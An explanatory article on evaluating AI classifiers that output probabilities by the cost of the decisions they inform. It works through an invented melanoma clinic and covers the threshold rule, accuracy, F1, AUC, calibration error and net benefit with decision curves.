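# Calibration metrics that account for the costs of acting on AI predictions

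## From a predicted probability to a decision

Many AI systems answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. A hospital model might estimate a patient's chance of sepsis at 12%, and a safety filter might estimate the chance that a message is a harmful request at 3%. A person or a program then has to decide whether to treat the patient or wait, or whether to block the message or let it through. Most of the usual scores for such models ignore what happens when that decision turns out wrong. Cost-aware evaluation uses the harm done by each kind of mistake to work out when a user should act on a prediction, then scores a model by how well people would fare if they followed its predictions. The idea came from weather forecasting about a century ago, and nearly all of it depends on one short calculation.

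### An example and some terms

Take an invented clinic where a model reads photographs of moles. For each patient the model gives a probability that the mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the doctor either refers the patient for a biopsy or sends them home. In a year 1,000 patients come, and 50 of them have a melanoma. The model gives only four different probabilities:

| Predicted probability | Patients | With melanoma | Without melanoma |
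|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 7 |

The *event* is the condition the model predicts, here melanoma. The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the event is present, 5% at this clinic. The action is referral. The decision is correct if the doctor refers a patient with a melanoma or sends home a patient without one. Referring a patient with a harmless mole is a *false alarm*, or false positive. Sending home a patient with a melanoma is a *false reassurance*, also called a false negative or a miss. If the doctor refers everyone with a predicted probability of 20% or above, 100 patients go for biopsy, 71 of them false alarms. Of the 900 sent home, 21 have a melanoma.

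*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients it put at 5%, 15 (5%) had a melanoma, and the other rows match too. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and the clinic's model reaches about 0.84. A model can have one property without the other. A model that gave every patient 5% would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. Dividing every probability in the table by three would make the model poorly calibrated but leave its AUC unchanged.

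A score is *proper* if no prediction has a better expected score than the true probability. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2015) gives the formal definition for losses, which are scores where lower is better. Squared error is a proper loss. If a patient's true chance of melanoma is 20%, a prediction of 20% has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a prediction of 0% and 0.25 for a prediction of 50%. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by reporting a probability higher or lower than the true one.

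### The threshold rule

Suppose a patient's probability of melanoma is p. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. Referral can then go wrong only if the mole is harmless, which has probability 1−p, so the average cost of referring many such patients is

(1−p) × cost of a false alarm.

Sending the patient home goes wrong only if there is a melanoma, so its average cost is

p × cost of a false reassurance.

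The doctor should refer when the second figure is at least as large as the first:

p × cost of a false reassurance ≥ (1−p) × cost of a false alarm.

Moving everything that contains p to the left gives

p × (cost of a false reassurance + cost of a false alarm) ≥ cost of a false alarm,

and dividing by the bracket gives

p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false reassurance).

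The fraction on the right is the *cost ratio*, c, which lies between 0 and 1. The rule is to act when p ≥ c. The *threshold* is the probability at which a user starts to act. If the probabilities are trustworthy, the best threshold is c.

If missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, then the threshold c is 1/(1+9) = 0.1, and the doctor should refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is 10% or more. For a patient at 20%, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from sending them home and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from referring them, so the doctor should refer them even though the mole is probably harmless. Referring only patients who are more likely than not to have melanoma would mean setting c = 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The base rate affects the decision only through p.

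### What a wrong decision costs

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so one can choose the unit freely. The convenient choice makes the two costs sum to 1: a false alarm then costs c and a false reassurance costs 1−c. Acting on a case with true probability p costs c(1−p) on average, and holding back costs (1−c)p. The second minus the first is

(1−c)p − c(1−p) = p − cp − c + cp = p − c.

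Taking the wrong action on a case adds |p − c|, the absolute difference between the probability p and the threshold c, to the expected loss. When c is 0.1, the choice hardly matters for a patient at 9% or 11%, but sending home a patient at 65% adds 0.55.

The clinic's totals bear this out. With c = 0.1, each false alarm costs 0.1 and each false reassurance 0.9.

| The doctor refers | Referrals | False alarms | False reassurances | Total cost |
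|---|---|---|---|---|
| no one | 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| patients at 65% | 20 | 7 | 37 | 34 |
| patients at 20% or above | 100 | 71 | 21 | 26 |
| patients at 5% or above | 400 | 356 | 6 | 41 |
| everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 95 |

The threshold of 0.1 falls between the 5% and 20% groups and gives the lowest total, 26. Sending the 20% group home adds 0.1 for each of its 80 patients, which raises the total by 8, to 34. Also referring the 5% group adds 0.05 for each of its 300 patients, which raises the total from 26 by 15, to 41.

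As a step in a proof, Kotłowski and Dembczyński used the |p−c| result to show that a model that does well on a strongly proper score also does well on cost-weighted decisions, at every cost ratio. A strongly proper score penalises a wrong probability by at least some fixed multiple of the squared error. The costs change only the decision threshold, so a developer can train the model before anyone has settled what the mistakes cost.

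The result also gives a way to measure the size of each error. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, built a score on a closely related idea. They weighted each error by the case's distance from the cutoff between the two classes, then divided the sum by the total weight of all cases. In one of their data sets, several people had judged each of 1.8 million online comments toxic or not, and the weight grew with the margin of the vote. A simple word-frequency model mislabelled 5.3% of the comments, but these carried only 1.8% of the total weight because most of them had split the voters. The gap was smaller for predicting high blood pressure, where the weight was the distance from the 130 mmHg cutoff. There, 21.7% of predictions were wrong, and these errors carried 14.8% of the total weight. A lopsided vote shows that a case is clear, but not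 how much harm a mistake on it would do. Putting the cutoff at an even vote also treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful.

### Where the rule came from

Anders Ångström set out the cost-loss model in a 1922 paper on the effectiveness of weather warnings. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather. If they don't, they lose L when it comes. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives a simple argument for when to protect. On days when the probability of bad weather is q, protection costs C and going without costs qL on average, so it pays to protect when q exceeds C/L.

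A false alarm wastes C, the cost of protection. A miss costs L−C more than the right decision, because protection would have cost C. The two sum to L, so the false alarm's share of the total is C/L, the same threshold as before. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to turn Ångström's table into one where a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1−c, and proves that c is the best threshold for a calibrated model.

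The few cost-loss ratios that people have measured are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its trucks once the chance of ice reaches one in eight.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1+B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. Withholding treatment from a sick patient forfeits B, so B is the cost of a false reassurance, H is the cost of a false alarm, and the formula equals c. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering a test first,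 which splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test and go by the result in between.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) brought the rule into machine learning. Elkan let all four outcomes have a cost and showed that, for making the decision, the four costs still reduce to a single threshold. He also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known data set on German bank loans includes a cost table with 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objected that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so both refusals must have the same cost. He was right, but the error doesn't change the threshold, which depends only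 on the difference in cost between lending and refusing for each kind of applicant. With either the original table or a corrected one, the bank should refuse when the chance of default is 1/6 or more.

Elkan advised training a model on the data as they are and accounting for costs afterwards, through the decision threshold. Later evidence fits this advice, since Kang and Mussmann found inconsistent benefits from weighting or resampling training examples by their costs.

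### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that p is accurate. Suppose the clinic's model reported a third of each true probability. The 20% group would be scored at about 7%, the doctor would send all 80 of those patients home, and the total cost would rise from 26 to 34 with no change in AUC. A doctor who knows how the probabilities are off can easily correct for the error. Flores and colleagues prove that the best cutoff is the score at which the observed frequency of the event equals c, whatever that score is. Relabelling the probabilities to match the observed frequencies, as forecasters do, is equivalent.

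Choosing a cutoff is harder when the user knows only that the predictions may be off by some amount. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the cutoff that minimizes the worst possible loss. If c is further from both 0 and 1 than the largest calibration error, the cutoff stays at c. If c is smaller than that error, the cutoff drops to twice c minus the error, or to zero if that is negative. With c = 0.1 and predictions that can be off by up to 0.15, the doctor should refer from 5% upwards, and with errors of 0.2 or more should refer everyone. The cutoff drops because, by the |p−c| result, the loss from a needless referral is at most 0.1, while the loss from wrongly withholding one can reach 0.9.

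The rule also treats the total cost of many decisions as the sum of their individual costs, which need not be equal. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a purchase gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 in annoyance if it was honest. Approving an honest purchase earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. Those figures put the threshold for refusal at a fraud probability of about 0.15 for a $100 purchase and below 0.04 for a $1,000 one. The rule cannot handle a decision that changes the costs of the next. False alarms may do this if people stop responding after several of them. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith recast the fable as a cost-loss problem, in which the villagers incur a cost C each time they run up the hill and a loss L if they stay put and the wolf comes. They then add a compliance rate, the probability that people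 act on a warning. False alarms that lower this rate lead to further costs later, which c as calculated above leaves out.

Using average costs also assumes that the user cares only about the long run. Richardson points out that someone who could not easily absorb a large loss will sensibly protect at probabilities lower than C/L. He replaces money with *utility*, a number for how good or bad each outcome is to that person, and the same formula then holds. In medicine, the numbers are seldom financial. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, call the ratio typically subjective and expect it to differ between clinicians and between patients, which leaves open whose ratio to use.

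A subtler mistake is to count the same harm in both p and the costs. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to stay on anticoagulants. If "disease" means having another clot, it is also the outcome the drug prevents, so the usual formula counts it twice. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and compare the untreated risk of another clot with the drug's harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug harmed 2 patients in 100 as badly as a clot would and prevented 80% of clots, it would be worth taking when the untreated risk of another clot was above 2.5%.

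### When there are only so many places

Finally, the rule assumes that the user can act on every case that passes the threshold, but often they cannot. Suppose the clinic has only 50 biopsy appointments a year. The 20 patients at 65% get one, and so do 30 of the 80 patients at 20%. The other 50 don't get a biopsy, although their probability is twice the threshold. This adds a cost of 0.1 per patient and raises the total from 26 to 31. If 60 patients had come in at 65%, nobody at 20% would have had a biopsy.

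When resources are limited, the cutoff depends on who else is in the queue. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) explains that the ordinary threshold depends only on costs, not on the data, so a limit on resources calls for a different one. The cost of a false alarm also changes, because an unneeded biopsy uses up an appointment that another patient may have needed. A cost assigned to the first patient alone cannot capture that effect.

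When a quota leaves fewer places than patients worth referring, only the model's ranking of patients matters. The model that reported a third of each true probability would fill the 50 appointments just as well as the original. Flores and colleagues therefore sort evaluation measures by whether decisions are independent or compete for a fixed number of places. Ranking measures such as AUC suit only the second kind of decision, and only if more people would benefit than there are places. With 200 appointments, the clinic should leave 100 empty, and it needs calibrated probabilities to know that.

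Capacity limits are often flexible in practice. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) used net benefit to evaluate a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. Net benefit credits correct alarms and subtracts false ones, with a weight set by the decision threshold. Having only three free beds reduced the achievable net benefit. Letting staff convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of it, with a higher penalty for each false alarm. Such a ward in effect has two thresholds, one for ordinary beds while any remain and a higher one for converted beds.

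## What accuracy, AUC and calibration error assume about costs

Anyone who knows c can apply the threshold rule directly, but most evaluations of AI models report accuracy, AUC or a calibration score without stating c. Picking the model with the better score still trades some false alarms against some false reassurances, and for most common scores we can work out how much weight each kind of error gets relative to the other.

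We can check this with the melanoma clinic example. The table lists three scores for the doctor's possible policies, along with the total cost when a missed melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (c = 0.1).

| The doctor refers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no one | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 45 |
| patients at 65% | 95.6% | 62.6% | 0.37 | 34 |
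| patients at 20% or above | 90.8% | 75.3% | 0.39 | 26 |
| patients at 5% or above | 63.8% | 75.3% | 0.20 | 41 |
| everyone | 5.0% | 50.0% | 0.10 | 95 |

The cheapest policy is to refer patients whose predicted risk is 20% or above. Accuracy peaks at a stricter policy that costs 8 more. Balanced accuracy is the same for the cheapest policy and for one that costs 15 more. F1 peaks at the cheapest policy, but only by coincidence.

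### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions. Flores and colleagues prove that it equals 1 − 2 × expected cost at c = 1/2. An error of either kind then costs 1/2, so the average cost per case is half the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. For example, referring only the 65% group leads to 44 errors among 1,000 patients, so the average cost is 0.022 and accuracy is 95.6%.

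Choosing a referral policy by accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad. The most accurate policy misses 37 of the 50 melanomas. Even referring no one is more accurate than the lowest-cost policy (95.0% versus 90.8%).

In the cost-loss model, equal error costs can have odd consequences. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction and a missed cancer can kill. If those are the only two harms, equal error costs (c = 1/2) mean that death is exactly twice as bad as erectile dysfunction. The factor is two rather than one because the cost of a miss in that model is the difference between the two harms.

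False positives and false negatives are sometimes equally costly, and accuracy is then a good measure if the base rate in use matches the one in the test data. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, doubts that this happens often. He argues that people assume equal costs because it is convenient, without considering how severe each error is in their problem.

### Balanced accuracy and the Youden index

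When an event is rare, a model that never raises an alarm has high accuracy. Two popular scores, balanced accuracy and the Youden index, are meant to correct for this. Both use *sensitivity*, the share of cases with the event that set off an alarm, and *specificity*, the share of cases without the event that don't. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and the Youden index is their sum minus 1, so they always rank policies in the same order.

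Suppose the doctor refers one more patient, whose probability of melanoma is p. On average this raises sensitivity by p/50 and lowers specificity by (1−p)/950. The gain exceeds the loss when p/(1−p) is greater than 50/950, that is, when p is above 5%. Both scores therefore imply a threshold equal to the base rate. The clinic's 5% group is exactly at this threshold. Referring those 300 patients catches 15 of the 50 melanomas and sends 285 of the 950 harmless moles for biopsy. Both shares are 30%, so balanced accuracy stays at 75.3% while the total cost rises from 26 to 41.

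A 5% threshold for biopsy implies that a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At a clinic where one patient in 1,000 had a melanoma, the same scores would imply that it was 999 times as bad, though neither the disease nor the biopsy had changed. Hand objects to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the highest Youden index at any threshold, because the costs it implies change with prevalence.

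Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should come from medical reasoning, and that searching for the one with the best Youden index is inconsistent with decision theory. The base rate can also be far above a sensible threshold. In their case study of ovarian tumours, the base rate is 49%, while the commonly recommended threshold for advanced surgery is 10%.

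### F1

F1 combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, which is another name for sensitivity. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low. In counts,

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all cases with the event).

The F1 formula does not include correct reassurances. If 10,000 more people with harmless moles came to the clinic and the doctor rightly sent them all home, accuracy would rise from 90.8% to 99.2% but F1 would stay at 0.39. F1 also depends on which outcome counts as the event. If harmless moles were the event, the same referrals among the original patients would give an F1 of 0.95.

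Van Calster and colleagues consider F1's omission of correct reassurances an important flaw in medicine, though they make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where correct negatives are not well defined. Expected cost also has no term for correct reassurances, but it doesn't need one because c already expresses how much worse a false alarm is than a correct reassurance. F1 doesn't let the user set this number, and the value it implies changes from model to model.

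In the F1 formula, referring one more patient with probability p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 as long as p is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the model can reach. For the clinic's model that is 0.39/2, or about 0.19, which treats a miss as about four times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold leads to the lowest-cost policy because the model gives nobody a probability between 5% and 20%, so thresholds of 0.19 and 0.1 select the same patients.

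A better model with a best F1 of 0.8 would have a threshold of 0.4, which implies that a miss is only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Improving the model would therefore lower the implied harm of a missed melanoma relative to a false alarm. A useless model would raise it. If a model gave every patient a 5% risk, referring everyone would give an F1 of 0.095. Half of that is just below 5%, so the F1-maximizing policy is to send all 1,000 patients for biopsy. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging every case maximizes F1 for any completely uninformative classifier, and note that this can be undesirable when the event is rare.

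Other combinations of precision and recall can have the same problem. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) rederives the result with calculus, then shows that the best threshold for half the product of precision and recall is half the precision, which also depends on the model.

### AUC

AUC needs no threshold, but Hand showed that it still depends on an assumption about costs. He considered a user who doesn't know the cost ratio c. For each possible c, the user finds the lowest cost that any threshold can give, then averages these costs, giving more weight to the likelier values of c. Hand proved that this average becomes AUC when the weights come from the distribution of the model's own scores. For a calibrated model, the weight on each cost ratio is then the share of cases to which the model gives that probability.

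Flores and colleagues write the result for calibrated models as

AUC = 1 − average cost / (2 × base rate × (1 − base rate)).

At the clinic the calculation runs as follows.

| Cost ratio c | Weight (share of patients with this score) | Lowest total cost at this c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60% | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 23.5 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 31.0 |
| 0.65 | 2% | 17.5 |

The weighted average is 15.6 per 1,000 patients, or 0.0156 per patient. Dividing by 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 gives 0.164, and subtracting that from 1 gives an AUC of 0.836, which matches the value from comparing pairs of patients. Most of the weight falls on c = 0.01, where a missed melanoma is 99 times as bad as a biopsy, and none falls on the clinic's own c of 0.1.

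The weights that AUC puts on values of c depend on the model. Suppose a calibrated rival gives a risk of 32% to 100 patients, 32 of whom have a melanoma, and 2% to the other 900, 18 of whom do. Its AUC is 0.78, well below the original model's 0.84, but at c = 0.1 a doctor using the rival would incur a total cost of 23 instead of 26. The rival has the lower total cost whenever a miss is between about 3 and 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Its AUC puts 90% of the weight on c = 0.02 and the rest on c = 0.32, both outside that range. Hand compares using weights that depend on the model to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

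Reversals like this can happen whenever neither model is better at every threshold. Hand expects this to be common, because developers mostly compare models that perform about equally well. He cites a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets, only one of which had a classifier that beat the rest at every threshold.

He proposed fixing the weights in advance and using the same ones for every model. Someone then has to choose them, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) accepts that no single set of weights is fully objective across all problems, because the choice depends on the problem and on the researcher's beliefs about the consequences of each error.

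Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They call this assumption overly optimistic, since the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. In their version, every cost ratio is equally likely and the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights on the cost ratios are the same for all models.

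The reply makes AUC coherent by assuming that cutoffs are chosen at random, but a doctor who knows that c is about 0.1 has no reason to choose one at random. By the reply's formula, the expected loss at the clinic would be 0.47, on a scale where costs are doubled to make them comparable with an error rate. A model that ranked every patient perfectly would still have an expected loss of 0.45, because nearly all the loss comes from the random cutoffs.

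Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's criticism doesn't apply to the ordinary meaning of AUC as a measure of ranking, which involves no costs. The assumption about costs enters when someone uses AUC to decide which model will lead to better decisions. Even then, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, AUC describes a model with ideally recalibrated probabilities, so it can overstate how well the actual model will do.

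Two common variants of AUC are meant to be more relevant to practice. Partial AUC counts only thresholds with at least some minimum sensitivity or specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that a minimum such as finding 90% of cancers can require very different thresholds in different settings. At the clinic, referring patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more finds 88% of the melanomas, so the doctor could reach 90% only by referring everyone, at a total cost of 95. The area under the precision-recall curve is often recommended for rare events. Like F1, it leaves out correct reassurances, and it changes with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the reasoning behind it, because the harm of missing an event can't be inferred from how rare the event is.

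### Expected calibration error

Since AUC depends only on ranking, researchers often report a calibration score beside it. The usual one is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps according to the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

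The clinic's model has an ECE of zero. The version that reported a third of each probability has an ECE of 0.033.

ECE gives the same weight to a gap of a given size wherever it occurs. Suppose again that c = 0.1. One model predicts 0.70 for a group of patients whose true probability is 0.80. The doctor correctly refers them, so the error does no harm. Another model predicts 0.05 for a group whose true probability is 0.15. The doctor sends them home, which by the |p − c| result loses 0.05 per patient. Both models have an ECE of 0.10. If c were 0.75, the first model would lose 0.05 per patient and the second would lose nothing, but both would still have an ECE of 0.10.

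A user with a single cost ratio needs much less than full calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* explains that the user's decisions are right as long as scores fall on the same side of the decision threshold c as the true probabilities. If the base rate might change after deployment, the probabilities need to be accurate across a range of values. Measures based on swap regret, which is what a user would have gained by consistently replacing each action with a better one, count calibration errors only when they lead to worse decisions.

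ECE also doesn't measure how informative the predictions are. A model that predicts 5% for all 1,000 patients has an ECE of zero, like the clinic's model. With c = 0.1, a doctor using it would refer no one, and the total cost would be 45, compared with 26 for the clinic's model.

Sources disagree about whether ECE is proper. Van Calster and colleagues list it as strictly proper, which would mean that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected value. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* cites several critics who say it is not a proper score. ECE can't be strictly proper, because the constant 5% prediction in the example above does as well as a more informative model. Even the true probabilities rarely reach an ECE of zero on a limited sample, because the frequency observed in each bin varies by chance. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the true probabilities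 had an average ECE of 0.033 on data sets of 1,000 people.

### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability of computer systems) and CHIL (machine learning in health care). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find the papers with a yes-or-no classifier and list the metrics they reported. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rechecked the papers Haiku had picked, and the researchers checked a few by hand.

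Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT, and AUC was a distant second at both. At CHIL, 78.8% of papers reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve appeared in 27.7% of CHIL papers, compared with 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities and amounts to an average of expected cost over all cost ratios. It appeared in fewer than 15% of papers at every conference, even when counted together with other uses of mean squared error. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, appeared in fewer than 5%.

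The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably sound, since the hand checks found both reported well. The figure for the Brier score is less reliable because Haiku had to choose from a fixed list of metric names for its summary, and the list included mean squared error but not the Brier score. Some papers may have used squared error only to train a model, as one hand-checked paper arguably did, and some Brier scores may have been missed.

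The survey also can't show how often researchers choose the wrong metric. AUC suits decisions about how to fill a limited number of places, so we would need to know how many papers dealt with such decisions. Sonnet's answers suggested very few did, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning than naming metrics. Many machine-learning papers use a classification task only to compare training methods, with no particular decision in mind. In those papers, assuming equal costs is more a convention than a mistake, though the assumption can easily remain when a hospital adopts the model.

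### A review of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for medical models by two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should have a clear focus, meaning that it either describes only statistical performance or, if it is meant to evaluate decisions, correctly accounts for the costs of errors. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same totals as the 2024 preprint.

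| Criteria met | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17 | AUC; six calibration measures, including ECE; seven measures of overall fit, including the Brier score and log loss; net benefit in two forms; expected cost |
| Clear focus only | 12 | accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Youden index, sensitivity, specificity, precision and six others |
| Proper only | 2 | partial AUC; area under the precision-recall curve |
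| Neither | 1 | F1 |

Correcting the entry for ECE would not alter these totals, since a measure can meet the first criterion without being strictly proper.

The review includes a simulation in which accuracy, an improper measure, favors worse probabilities. The simulation used 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people, generated from known probabilities with an event rate of about 30%, and compared the true probabilities with ten altered versions at a threshold of 0.1. One version divided every probability below 0.5 by ten and pushed the rest close to 1, so only people with a true probability of at least 0.5 passed the threshold. Accuracy rose from 41% to 74%, but net benefit fell from 0.231 to 0.096. These net benefits imply that, at c = 0.1, decisions based on the altered probabilities had nearly three times the expected cost.

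Accuracy implies a threshold of 0.5, and balanced accuracy implies a threshold at the base rate. At those thresholds, no altered version of the probabilities beat the true ones on the corresponding score. Van Calster and colleagues say that F1 also behaves well when the threshold equals the base rate, but a result from Lipton and colleagues implies that this holds only when the base rate is near half the best F1. In the simulation, the base rate was about 0.30 and half the best F1 was about 0.28, too close to distinguish. At the melanoma clinic, the base rate is 0.05 and half the best F1 is 0.19, and setting the threshold at the base rate cuts F1 from 0.39 to 0.20.

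The review still recommends reporting AUC for every medical prediction model. It rejects the charge that AUC is misleading, because AUC is a statistical measure of discrimination and was never meant to determine whether to use the model. It adds that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Good calibration and discrimination together don't show it either.

They also recommend a calibration plot of observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event. ECE is optional, because a single number doesn't show where the probabilities are wrong or in which direction. A calibration plot shows both, so a doctor whose threshold is 10% can check the curve near 10%.

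The defence of AUC and the criticism of it are mostly compatible. Van Calster and colleagues want AUC reported beside a measure that includes costs, while Hand and Flores object to using AUC in place of such a measure. Van Calster and Flores still differ over what to do when one model has the better AUC and another has the better calibration. Flores and colleagues complain that AUC and ECE are in different units, so they can't be added up to see which model is better overall. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to keep the two apart to find out what needs fixing. Poor discrimination suggests looking for better predictors, while poor calibration may mean that the patients or the setting differ from those the developers had in mind.

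## Net benefit and decision curves

When one model ranks patients better and another gives more accurate probabilities, a doctor needs to know which leads to better decisions, or whether to use neither. In 2011 Nam and colleagues compared two such models, both of which predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer in men with high levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The Sunnybrook model had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for the PCPT model, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. As Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decision curve analysis*, a decision curve showed that neither model did better than offering every man a biopsy, except for men who would want a risk above 30% before having one, and few men would set their threshold that high.

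Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, and it is now routine in medical research. A search for the term in PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned more than 3,400 results for 2022, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*.

### The formula

Net benefit is the share of correct alarms minus a weighted share of false alarms:

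net benefit = correct alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × c / (1 − c),

where n is the number of cases and c is the threshold. The weight follows from the threshold rule. If a false alarm costs c and a false reassurance costs 1 − c, a correct alarm is worth 1 − c, because it prevents a false reassurance. Dividing both by 1 − c makes a correct alarm worth 1 and a false alarm cost c/(1 − c). In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% but not below, so each unnecessary biopsy cancels a quarter of a cancer found.

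The threshold determines both which patients get an alarm and how much weight false alarms carry. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, point out that consistency requires using the same number for both.

At the melanoma clinic, where c is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9, referring patients with a predicted risk of 20% or above gives 29 correct alarms and 71 false ones among 1,000 patients. The net benefit is 0.029 − 0.071/9 = 0.021, which is equivalent to finding 21 melanomas per 1,000 patients with no needless biopsies. Referring no one has a net benefit of zero, and referring everyone has one of 0.05 − 0.95/9 = −0.056. The highest possible net benefit is the base rate, here 0.05, which requires finding every melanoma with no false alarms.

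Like expected cost, and unlike F1, the formula can safely leave out correct reassurances, because the weight already accounts for them. Net benefit is in fact expected cost on another scale:

net benefit = base rate − expected cost / (1 − c).

The clinic's lowest cost of 26 per 1,000 patients gives 0.05 − 0.026/0.9 = 0.021 again. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent formula in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* and conclude that the two measures favour the same model at any one threshold. Because the divisor changes with c, the measures can favour different models when averaged over several thresholds.

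### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw a decision curve, one calculates net benefit at each threshold in a chosen range, for the model and for acting on everyone. Acting on no one is a flat line at zero. These are some points on the clinic's curve:

| Threshold | Patients the model refers | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| 5% | 400 | 0.025 | 0 |
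| 10% | 100 | 0.021 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.011 | −0.188 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.006 | −0.900 |

The reader finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and picks the strategy with the highest net benefit there. The line for acting on everyone crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. Below that point the model has to beat acting on everyone, and above it, acting on no one.

A doctor who thinks a missed melanoma is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy has a threshold of 10%, whatever the curve looks like. The clinic's model has a higher net benefit at 2% than at 10%, but that is no reason to refer patients at 2%. People often misread the curve by looking for the threshold at which the model does best. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest relabelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the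 horizontal axis "preference", which makes this mistake harder to make.

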